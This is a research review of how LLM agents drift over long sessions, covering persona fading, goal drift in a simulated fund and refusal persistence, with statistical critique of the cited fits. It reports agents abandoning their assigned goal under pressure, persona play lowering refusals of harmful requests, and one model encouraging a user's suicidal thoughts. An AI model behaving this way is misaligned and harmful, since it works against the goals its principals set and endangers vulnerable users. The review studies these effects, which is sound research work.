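Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, extended the conversation to 102 turns. Seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers fixed all the user messages in advance so that users couldn't speed up a persona's fading by reacting to it. They also ran the dialogues without a persona to see each model's default behavior.

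A judge model rated each reply for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. All three ratings fell in both the task dialogues and the interviews. In the task dialogues, they were significantly below their starting level by turn 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final turns. Interview questions repeatedly prompt the model to act out the character, so each one may serve as a small reminder of the role.

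As the personas faded, the models behaved more like the same models without a persona, rather than erratically. Their scores on five personality traits moved away from the character's and toward the no-persona scores, and the number of word patterns that distinguished their text from the no-persona text fell by 41%. For system identification, this means a researcher can measure the level toward which the persona decays in a separate run instead of estimating it from the curve.

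Larger models kept their personas better, although even the largest models' personas faded somewhat. An earlier study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), found instead that the larger of its nine models changed more when pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes. However, its main comparison gave the models no persona, so it measured changes in their default character rather than the loss of an assigned one.

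### Conversations of the same length on different topics

*The Assistant Axis* had three open-weight models play 275 roles, then found the direction in each model's activations from the average role to the model's default behavior. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models moved slightly during coding and writing help but stayed in the assistant range. They moved much further away when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. This pattern held for all three tested models and with each of the three models that played the user.

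The gradual drift that these curves appear to show may have come from the user. The latest user message alone explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. An agent with a carry-over coefficient of 0 reacts only to the latest message. If the user becomes a little more distressed each turn, its replies will also change a little each turn, and it will appear to have a long memory.

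The regression doesn't prove that the models lacked memory. Successive messages in a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest message also carries information about earlier ones. A regression on both the latest message and the previous position would better show whether the models had memory, and randomizing the order of the messages would be better still.

### Coding sessions: an early shift, then little change

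*ContextEcho* applied its forked probes to much longer sessions. In the main comparison, 23 models read the same coding session, and 17 of them had a drift gap of at least 0.30 points, meaning that the real session made their answers less assistant-like than filler did. (One of the 17, Kimi K2.6, had only one measurement point instead of 12.)

The size of the shift varied widely among models from the same developer, from +0.25 to +0.83 for NVIDIA's and from −0.15 to +0.47 for Cohere's. It also varied by type of question. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 for questions about coding and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" The models still identified themselves correctly, but they mainly became more likely to express preferences and talk about themselves.

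*The Assistant Axis* found that coding conversations stayed in the assistant range, but it measured the coding replies themselves, while *ContextEcho* asked personal questions in the middle of the work. An agent could keep a normal tone in its coding replies and still answer a personal question differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

To see when the shift began, *ContextEcho* took closely spaced measurements at the start of the session in four Claude models. The table shows the drift gap at six of the eight points:

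| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The margin of error is roughly ±0.4 for the three models that drifted, so their later ups and downs mean little. All three were already close to their long-run level by step 25 of a 9,643-step session.

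Drift followed the same general pattern in the larger test, which used 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5. It was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through each session. On average, the gap was 0.04 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first third. None of the 57 curves showed a detectable trend or oscillation.

The flatness is limited evidence that drift does not grow over a session. In the main runs, the model saw only a fixed-size window of the session, so its context did not grow with the session. *ContextEcho* repeated the test with untruncated histories and found a change of +0.01 from beginning to end, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.18. The average gap in the main test was only 0.165, so this interval includes a doubling of the drift.

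Compaction didn't remove the drift either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average. The confidence interval, −0.074 to +0.019, lay within the ±0.08 that the researchers had chosen in advance as too small to matter. However, the measurements could have missed a brief reset. In the session that all 23 models read, they came about 100 agent steps after compaction. If drift returned as quickly as it first appeared, it would have returned by then.

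In September 2026, *ContextEcho* added three newer models. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, the largest in the multi-session tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 had +0.16 and GPT-6 had +0.01. Newer models therefore don't reliably drift less. The scores came from a single judge. A disagreement between judges as large as the one over Sonnet 5 could account for Fable 5.1's gap but not Opus 5's.

### Goals: old histories can pull new models off course

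In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent bought and sold stocks at each step, which represented one quarter. Every stock suited either the assigned goal or a competing one, so the researchers could calculate a drift score from 0 to 1 directly from the trades.

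Some of these runs included emails and news articles that argued for the competing goal. These are a sustained input, so the results don't describe undisturbed drift. After 30 steps, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift was much lower when the system prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one.

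Another test came closer to an undisturbed run. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Nobody argued for profit, and the runs varied in how long the agent had been pursuing it. Drift grew with the length of this phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

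*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models had drift scores of zero through 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave them the history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and let them continue for ten steps, still under pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.

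In control terms, this experiment starts the system away from its usual level and records whether it returns. It reveals differences between models that the 30-step runs did not. A model that scored zero throughout could be strongly attracted to its goal or could never have left it.

The two studies also score drift differently, which affects any estimate of recovery. Arike and colleagues used a running total. If an agent invested entirely in the wrong stocks for ten steps and then entirely in the right ones for 20, with the same budget at each step, its final score would still be 0.33. Menon and colleagues scored the current state, so an agent's score could return to zero once it corrected its portfolio.

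Even a score based only on the current state can depend on past actions, because the environment preserves their effects. In the longest goal-switching runs, several newer models invested new money correctly after taking over but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they already held. If a portfolio starts with 100 units of the wrong stocks and the agent adds 10 units of the right ones at each step, half the portfolio will still be wrong after ten steps, even though every purchase was right. A half-life fitted to this score would partly measure how slowly new purchases dilute the old holdings. Scoring new purchases and old holdings separately would avoid the problem.

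Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. Most models recovered better there after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest this is because the task is simpler. Being able to reorder the queue at any step, with no old investments to sell, may also have helped.

### Refusal: safer as the persona fades

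Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested refusal in their 102-turn dialogues. They added test requests to copies of the dialogue history at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue. Some requests were harmful, while others only sounded harmful, such as "How do I kill a python script?"

At the start of the dialogue, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. As the dialogue went on, they refused more, until their refusal rates reached or passed those of the models without a persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone when it had no dialogue history, but refused the same question after 102 turns. This probably happened because the character was fading and the model's default caution was returning.

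Refusals of harmless requests followed a different pattern, rising in the interviews and falling in the task dialogues. A single refusal rate that mixed both kinds of request could therefore stay flat while the agent's behavior changed. An identification experiment needs to measure the two separately.

The first measurement after the start came at about turn 11, and refusals of harmful requests were already significantly higher by then. The rate could have risen gradually over those turns or jumped after one or two. Estimating a half-life of a few turns would require several measurements before turn 11.

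Long conversations do not always make a model safer. These characters, several of them villains, started out less cautious than the default, so they refused more as they moved toward it. A conversation that moves the model away from its default could make it refuse less. In *The Assistant Axis*, a two-turn test found that models further from their assistant character after the first turn tended to comply with more harmful requests on the second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated therapy conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

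### Length or content?

Longer sessions contain both more tokens and more examples of particular behavior. To separate the two effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's profit-seeking history with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The models then drifted much less than they had with the real history, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. Distance from the system prompt was therefore not enough to explain the drift.

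A follow-up experiment kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these nonsense replies, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern in their context. The evidence is only suggestive, because few of the correlations with the original drift scores were significant. Also, an agent that copied the nonsense couldn't trade at all, which counted as maximum drift even though the agent would not have adopted the competing goal.

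Persona studies also suggest that the content of the context affects drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that task dialogues eroded personas faster than interviews did, even at equal numbers of tokens. *ContextEcho* found that shuffled text from the real session, or text from an unrelated real session, had about the same effect as the original, while filler did not. The effect depended on having real agent work in the context, and the order of that work made little difference.

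Drift may also depend on which agent the history came from. Histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced roughly twice as much drift in the same model as histories from OpenAI's Codex CLI. The users and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing style.

The shuffling result helps in choosing a model. In a system with a short memory, recent inputs count most, so changing the order of the inputs should change the output. The output might stay the same if the coding session supplies much the same input throughout, or if the session's effect reaches a ceiling so quickly that more input adds nothing. A linear model can reproduce the first case but not the second.

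Length still plays a part, since filler alone accounts for much of the difference between a long coding session and a fresh one. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, most models also drifted more after 32 steps of the temporary goal than after 16. But the longer runs had twice as many examples of that goal, so they don't show whether the length or the extra examples caused the increase.

### Which curves could a first-order model produce?

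If the ordinary input to an agent is roughly constant, the first-order model becomes

y[t+1] = a·y[t] + c

where a is the carry-over coefficient and c is the constant push from the session. Its solution is

y[t] = L + (y[0] − L)·aᵗ, with L = c / (1 − a)

When a is between 0 and 1, the curve approaches the level L without overshooting, covering the same fraction of the remaining distance at each step.

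| Measure | Shape of the curve | Could a first-order model produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings over 102 turns, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Gradual decline toward the default | Yes, but not with the same a and c for interviews and task dialogues |
| Answer quality in task dialogues, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Rise, then fall | No |
| Position in therapy conversations, *The Assistant Axis* | Movement away from the default over 15 turns | Yes, but so could an agent with no memory and a changing user |
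| Persona in coding sessions, *ContextEcho* | Early rise, then nearly flat | Yes |
| Goal adherence of newer models, Menon and colleagues | No change over 30 steps | Yes, with any carry-over coefficient |

In *ContextEcho*, Haiku 4.5's gap averaged 0.88 from step 100 onward. With that as the final level, a starting value of 0 and a carry-over coefficient of 0.77 per agent step, the equation predicts gaps of 0.20, 0.64 and 0.88 at steps 1, 5 and 25. The measured gaps were 0.24, 0.64 and 0.80. A coefficient of 0.77 implies a half-life of under three steps.

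For Sonnet 4.6, a final level of 0.80 and a coefficient of 0.93 predict gaps of 0.06, 0.24 and 0.67. The measured gaps are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.68. The second prediction, for step 5, looks too high, as if the drift started after a delay, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The half-life would be about ten steps, or a little over one turn at this session's average of 7.8 steps per turn.

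Many other curves would fit equally well, because there are so few early points and the margins are so wide. Still, the calculation shows that an experimenter could easily miss the whole transition. The 12 points used for the 23-model comparison start at step 100, when both of these models would already have been at their final level. Someone who measured only from there would see a flat line and couldn't tell how fast the models had drifted.

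Two opposing effects may explain why answer quality rises and then falls. As a persona fades, staying in character should interfere less with accuracy, so answers should improve, but a long history of unrelated tasks may make them worse. The sum of two first-order processes with different speeds can produce such a curve, although one alone cannot. The models without a persona also got worse late in the task dialogues, so subtracting their scores would remove the part of the decline unrelated to the persona.

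A flat curve leaves the carry-over coefficient a undetermined. If y[0] and c are both 0, the equation gives 0 at every step for any value of a. That is why GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B could look the same for 30 steps and then behave very differently when they inherited a drifted history. To estimate how quickly a stable agent recovers, an experimenter has to disturb it.

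## Does drift settle at a level that a simple model can predict?

Several of the undisturbed curves flatten after a while. If a first-order model describes the agent, fitting it to such a curve should give the level at which drift settles and the carry-over coefficient. Two studies come close to this. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted a first-order equation to the gap between a model and a reference, and concluded that a restoring force pulls drift toward an equilibrium. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) modeled refusal and two other behaviors as switching between two states, and concluded that a behavior tends to persist once it appears. In both studies, an agent with little or no memory could have produced most of the published numbers.

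### Measuring the distance from GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage in each of eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone, with 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, asking first for a slightly more conversational tone, then for a personal anecdote, and pushing harder in later turns. In the second, models played customers of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. Each customer had a goal and a personality to keep to.

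The drift score D[t] was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the tested model and GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. GPT-4.1 represented a model that keeps to the goal.

This score has two weaknesses as a measure of drift. Even at the first turn, different models assign different probabilities to the same text, so much of a divergence of 15 may not be drift. And if the conversation makes both models drift in the same way, the score won't change. Comparing the tested model with a fresh copy of itself would avoid both problems.

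Comparing GPT-4.1 with itself should give a divergence of zero. Dongre and colleagues describe this divergence as below 0.05, but they fitted an equilibrium of 1.8 for GPT-4.1. Something in the procedure, perhaps random variation, therefore adds to the divergence even when a model is compared with itself.

### Fitting the recurrence

Dongre and colleagues proposed this equation for the score:

D[t+1] = D[t] + g(D[t]) + η[t] − δ[t]

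Here g is the systematic tendency to rise or fall from a given level, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive at low scores and negative at high ones, it acts as a restoring force. To look for one, they regressed each change in the score on the current score:

D[t+1] − D[t] = a + b·D[t] + noise

A negative slope b means that high scores tend to fall. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, which they took as the equilibrium level.

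Adding D[t] to both sides turns this into the familiar first-order model:

D[t+1] = a + (1 + b)·D[t] + noise

The carry-over coefficient is therefore 1 + b. The agent in the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.8, would have a slope of −0.2.

The table gives the six published fits. The carry-over coefficients and the last column are calculated from the published values. R² is the share of variance that a fit explains.

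| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Carry-over | Equilibrium | R² for the change | R² for the next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
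| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

All the slopes are negative, as a restoring force would require. But for GPT-4.1 without reminders and for Llama 70B, the carry-over coefficient is almost zero, so the current score barely helps predict the next one.

The coefficient in the last row is −1.44, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 on the next turn, then 2.09, and reaches a size of 13 after seven turns. If this equation were right, the score would swing above and below 17.6 by growing amounts instead of settling there. The theory in *Drift No More?* assumes a coefficient between 0 and 1, and only the first row meets that condition.

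### Why pure noise gives a slope near −1

Suppose there is no restoring force and no memory. The score at each turn is a constant m plus independent noise e[t] with variance σ²:

D[t] = m + e[t]

The change from one turn to the next is e[t+1] − e[t]. The noise in the current score appears in the change with a minus sign, so the covariance between the two is −σ². The slope of a regression is this covariance divided by the variance of the current score:

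b = −σ² / σ² = −1

The change from one score to the next has variance 2σ², so its correlation with the first score is −1/√2, or about −0.71, and R² is 0.5. An unusually high score is probably followed by a lower one because most scores are lower.

The fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders closely match this. Their slopes are −0.96 and −1.05, and both have an R² of 0.494.

Short records lower the estimated slope further. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) approximates the average error in an estimated carry-over coefficient as −(1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true coefficient and n is the number of observations. With eight turns and no carry-over, the average error is about −0.13, so noise alone should give a slope of about −1.13. The median of the six published slopes is −1.15. Sørbye and colleagues warn that the formula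 is only rough for such short records.

Each fit seems to use only one eight-turn series, possibly an average over several conversations. The published rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be for exactly seven pairs of consecutive scores. With seven pairs, the R² values imply standard errors of 0.4 to 1.0 for the slopes, so none of the six slopes differs significantly from −1.

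Dongre and colleagues also cite rank correlations below −0.7 as evidence of a restoring force, but two of the six values in their table are weaker, at −0.32 and −0.54. Noise alone would give roughly −0.7.

Medical researchers have argued over the same regression in studies of stroke recovery. Patients with the lowest initial scores tend to improve the most, but critics objected that unrelated initial and final scores would also give a slope of −1 and a correlation of about −0.71. In *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) reply that regressing the change on the first score is the same model as regressing the second score on the first. They are right about the algebra, so a slope of −1 here correctly estimates zero carry-over from the first score to the second. Comparing that slope with 0 is a mistake, because 0 is the slope for a score that wanders without limit,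 and ruling out such wandering doesn't show that anything pulls the score back.

The two ways of writing the model can give very different values of R², because one predicts the change in score and the other predicts the next score. For GPT-4.1 without reminders, the fit explains 49% of the variance in the change but only 0.2% of the variance in the next score, which is the relevant figure for predicting drift.

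None of this proves that the models lacked memory. If the true coefficient were 0.8, the formula from Sørbye and colleagues implies that the average estimate from eight turns would be only about 0.38. Individual estimates would also vary widely, since the typical error in the same paper's simulations was 0.26 even with 15 observations. Measurement error lowers the estimate further. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes how this kind of bias made blood pressure drugs seem more potent in patients with very high initial readings, a pattern that disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

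A coefficient of zero could also mean that the agent fully corrects every deviation within one turn. Only a deliberate disturbance would show whether it does.

### The equilibrium is mostly an average

When b is −1, the equilibrium formula reduces to the mean of the scores from the second turn through the last, so it gives no information beyond that mean about where the score is heading.

Horváth (2026) makes this point about the same type of fit in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*. Horváth had nine small language models continue 1,000 different prompts for 1,000 tokens each, then tracked the distance between the internal activations of pairs of texts. The distances fell at first and then fluctuated around a plateau. Most of the data came from the plateau, so the fitted equilibrium matched the plateau's mean by construction. The fitted coefficient mainly reflected the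 fluctuations on the plateau, so it did not reliably show how quickly the distances had reached it.

The regression can even yield an equilibrium when none exists. Suppose the score rises by half a point every turn, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 4, similar to the residuals for Llama 70B. Over seven pairs of turns, the steady rise adds 1 to the noise variance of 16, for a total of 17. The expected slope, before any small-sample bias, is −16/17, or about −0.94. A researcher would interpret this negative slope as a restoring force and report a finite equilibrium, even though the drift keeps growing.

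The scores themselves are better evidence against runaway drift. They moved up and down within a band for eight turns, even though the user's requests became increasingly disruptive. In the τ-bench conversations, divergence also stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. These results suggest that errors did not compound at every turn, but they apply only to conversations of about that length.

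A fair test of the recurrence would be to predict turns that were not used to fit it. Ecologists face a similar problem when they ask whether crowding regulates the size of animal populations. In *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation*, Gebreyohannes and Houlahan (2024) compared predictions for more than 16,000 populations in 14 datasets, using two models with regulation and two simpler ones without it. Neither model with regulation predicted significantly better than both simpler models in any dataset. In ten datasets, a model that used only a mean of past values had the smallest average error.

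Drift researchers could apply the same standard. If the recurrence predicts new turns no better than the agent's average score does, they should report the average and leave out the half-life.

### What the reminders changed

Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 3 and 6 of the rewriting task and at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. In one published example with a 130-word limit, Llama 8B wrote 170 words at turn 2 and 160 at turn 3. After a reminder at turn 4, it wrote 125.

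They report that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but Llama 70B's rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Llama 8B's fell from 20.4 to 17.6, which means little when the fitted equation is unstable. The regression is also a poor way to detect the effect. It uses one constant, a, for the whole conversation, although the reminders arrived at only two turns. A better equation gives them their own term:

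D[t+1] = a + φ·D[t] + c·r[t] + noise

Here r[t] is 1 when the model receives a reminder and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c measures the reminder's immediate effect, and φ determines how quickly that effect fades. Seven pairs of scores are far too few to estimate three numbers reliably, but the estimation becomes practical with many conversations.

The theoretical account of reminders also needs a correction. *Drift No More?* gives an upper limit on the distance from equilibrium:

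|D[t] − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D[0] − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

In this formula, λ is the carry-over coefficient, ε is the largest possible noise, and δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders. If reminders are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the formula would require a distance below zero, which is impossible. In a linear model, regular reminders instead lower D* by δ̄/(1 − λ).

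The τ-bench results are more informative. The table shows averages over all turns, with the judge's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Judge score without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

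Divergence fell by 6–12%, and judge scores rose by about half to three quarters of a point. These averages include the first three turns, which came before any reminder, so the improvement in later turns may have been larger.

However, the judge's scores aren't an independent check on the divergence, because the judge, OpenAI's o1, received GPT-4.1's reply labeled as the ideal reference. A model could therefore improve on both measures by becoming more like GPT-4.1. A third measure, the similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's replies, fell slightly for two of the three models.

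Most models' divergence dropped immediately after a reminder, and in some cases it later rose again. The reminders probably helped these models stay in their roles. But each conversation had two reminders with only three turns between them, which is too little data to estimate a half-life reliably.

### Refusal as a two-state chain

Simhi and colleagues studied behaviors that are either present or absent in a reply. They tested refusal, hallucination, which they defined broadly as giving a wrong answer, and sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's opinion of the user's own answer instead of judging the answer on its merits. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of six datasets and three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B). Each conversation opened with an example exchange, and in the refusal datasets this example was a refusal.

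The replies were labeled by searching for typical phrases, such as "I can't" for refusal. A manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% were mislabeled.

They then modeled each conversation as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Let p be the probability that a refusal follows a refusal, and q the probability that an answer follows an answer. If r[t] is the probability of a refusal at turn t, then

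r[t+1] = p·r[t] + (1 − q)·(1 − r[t])

The first term covers conversations that are currently in the refusing state, and the second covers those that switch into it. Rearranging gives

r[t+1] = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)·r[t]

This is the first-order model again, with a carry-over coefficient of p + q − 1. Simhi and colleagues report p + q, the trace (diagonal sum) of the chain's transition matrix, which is 1 plus the carry-over coefficient. A trace of 1 means the chain has no memory, and a trace of 2 means it never leaves its first state.

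On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly harmful requests, refusals followed 90% of refusals and 33% of answers. The carry-over coefficient is the difference between these rates, 0.57, so the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.57, or about 1.2 turns. Under this model, the difference shrinks to 32 percentage points one turn later and 19 points the turn after that.

The half-lives below are calculated in the same way. The last two columns come from further tests by Simhi and colleagues.

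| Behavior and dataset | Trace | Half-life in turns | Trace with shuffled questions | Trace with the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.3 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
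| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

A half-life of a third of a turn means that only about 12% of the effect remains at the next reply. This half-life can't be observed directly because nothing happens between turns.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets, broadly similar to those of the open models. Simhi and colleagues didn't test the two closed models for refusal, because their providers' filters might have blocked requests before the models could respond.

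### Similar questions can look like memory

The main experiment had a confound. To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues followed each question with the most similar one remaining. A request about making a weapon would tend to precede another about weapons, and a model without memory might refuse both.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model's history has no effect on its responses. The model refuses 97% of requests on 70% of topics and 25% of requests on the others, and consecutive requests are always on the same topic. After a refusal, the topic is likely to be one the model usually refuses, so 90% of refusals are followed by another refusal. Similarly, 69% of answers are followed by another answer. The trace is 1.59, almost exactly as in the two refusal datasets, although the model's carry-over coefficient is zero.

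Economists have long faced this problem, for example when they study whether past unemployment causes future unemployment. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity (2025)* distinguishes true persistence, in which the past state affects the next one, from spurious persistence, which comes from unrecorded differences between individuals. In a conversation, unrecorded differences between topics can also produce spurious persistence.

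Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence. The refusal traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04, with half-lives under a third of a turn. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. But shuffling would also have removed persistence caused by similar questions, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

It does show that a refusal had little effect on how these models handled an unrelated next question. The image-generating system in *The Violation State*, by contrast, refused nearly everything after one trigger. This difference makes a flag in the surrounding software a more plausible explanation for that case.

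In a further test that better separated the causes, Simhi and colleagues selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B had received both after a reply with the behavior and after one without it, then compared its responses to the same question. The refusal traces were only 1.17 and 1.05. This drop from the main results suggests that similar questions accounted for much of the apparent memory for refusals, although the comparison is imperfect because the main results averaged three models and used a wider range of questions. The sycophancy traces changed less, to 1.20 and 1.13.

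Conversation history had some influence on whether a model refused. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same question with the same history should get the same reply. Yet Llama 3.1 8B refused some questions in one conversation and answered them in another. This happened for 10% of the repeated questions in SORRY-Bench and 16% of those in Do-Not-Answer. The other 84–90% were either always refused or always answered, so for most requests, the question seems to have mattered more than the history.

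### Does one turn of memory suffice?

The half-lives are calculated on the assumption that only the latest state matters. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing conversations with the same recent states but a different state two or three turns back. The latest state had by far the strongest influence, but the earlier ones also had some. If the earlier states' influence comes from the model, a half-life of 1.2 turns is too short, because part of the effect lasts longer than it would if only the latest state mattered.

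In the invented example, the latest reply changes the probability of a refusal by 59 percentage points, and the reply before it changes that probability by 51 points. The effect declined much more sharply in the real data. Long runs of questions on one topic therefore can't be the whole explanation, although topics that changed every question or two could produce such a decline without any memory.

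Simhi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged the activations at the start of replies that showed a behavior, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34–67 degrees for refusal, 15–28 for sycophancy and 6–14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a "geometric trap", in which a model has to move further through its internal space to change its behavior.

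The shuffled conversations count against this interpretation. Shuffling brought the traces down nearly to 1 but hardly changed the angles. For Llama 3.1 8B on SORRY-Bench, for instance, the angle was 67 degrees in the original order and 69 degrees after shuffling. A large angle is therefore not enough to trap a model in a behavior. The angle may only reflect how distinctly the model represents refusing and answering. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

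### Changing the reply but not the question

A researcher could separate the effect of the agent's memory from the effect of similar questions by keeping every user message fixed and changing only one of the agent's earlier replies. For example, the user might make a borderline request at turn 5 that the agent sometimes refuses. The researcher copies the session, inserts a refusal into one copy and an answer into the other, and sends both copies the same questions from turn 6 onward.

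If the coefficient of 0.57 reflects memory, refusal rates in the two copies should differ by about 57 percentage points at turn 6 and 32 points at turn 7. If it comes entirely from similar questions, the rates should be the same. Running the experiment once with related questions and once with unrelated ones would also show whether memory depends on a coherent conversation.

Other researchers have used parts of this design. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words (2026)* replayed the same user messages but replaced all of the model's replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged". Because this also shortens the history, the study added a control for length. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control (2026)* restarted text revisions from the same draft and feedback, with or without the earlier drafts. In a pilot with 60 restarts, removing the earlier drafts raised the share of runs that escaped a repeating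 pattern from 10% to 67%, although at most 5% completed the task.

The direction of a refusal's effect may differ between models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models (2026)*, an earlier refusal of an unrelated request made seven of nine models less likely to comply with a fixed request and the other two more likely.

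## What happens after a single disruptive message?

An agent's impulse response is hard to measure because a disruptive message stays in the session. A furnace receives heat only while its burner fires, but a single insult from a user remains in the model's input for every later reply until the software truncates or summarizes that part of the context. A message meant to correct the agent also remains in the input.

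### A brief message can be a lasting input

Let u[t] be 1 on the turn when the insult arrives and 0 on every other turn. The number of insults in the context, v[t], is

v[t] = v[t−1] + u[t]

One insult raises v from 0 to 1, where it stays. The user supplied an impulse, but the model received a step.

In the 0.8 equation, the effect of a single insult starts at 0.5 and fades. If the tone instead responds at every turn to the insults in the context, v[t] replaces u[t], and the same insult produces the step response, which climbs from 0.5 toward 2.5. If the software removes the insult after ten turns, the deviation peaks at 2.23 and then halves every 3.1 turns. A researcher who fitted a single half-life to this whole curve would partly be measuring how long the software keeps the insult in the context.

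Real agents probably fall between these two cases, because text can lose influence while it is still in the context. *DIAL* (2026), which studies ways of steering a model toward a chosen concept, includes a ten-turn test that kept every reply in the context. When the instruction appeared only in the first turn, one of the trained models lost the concept from the second turn on. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found a longer-lasting influence. Information given to models still had a substantial influence four turns after a later message replaced it. The paper measured this influence by blocking the model's access to the original statement.

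A researcher can reasonably study either the model alone or the whole agent, including the software that manages its context. Users deal with the whole agent, so its response is usually more useful to know. But that response may change when a developer changes the compaction settings, so researchers should report those settings along with the half-life.

### How often do identical runs disagree?

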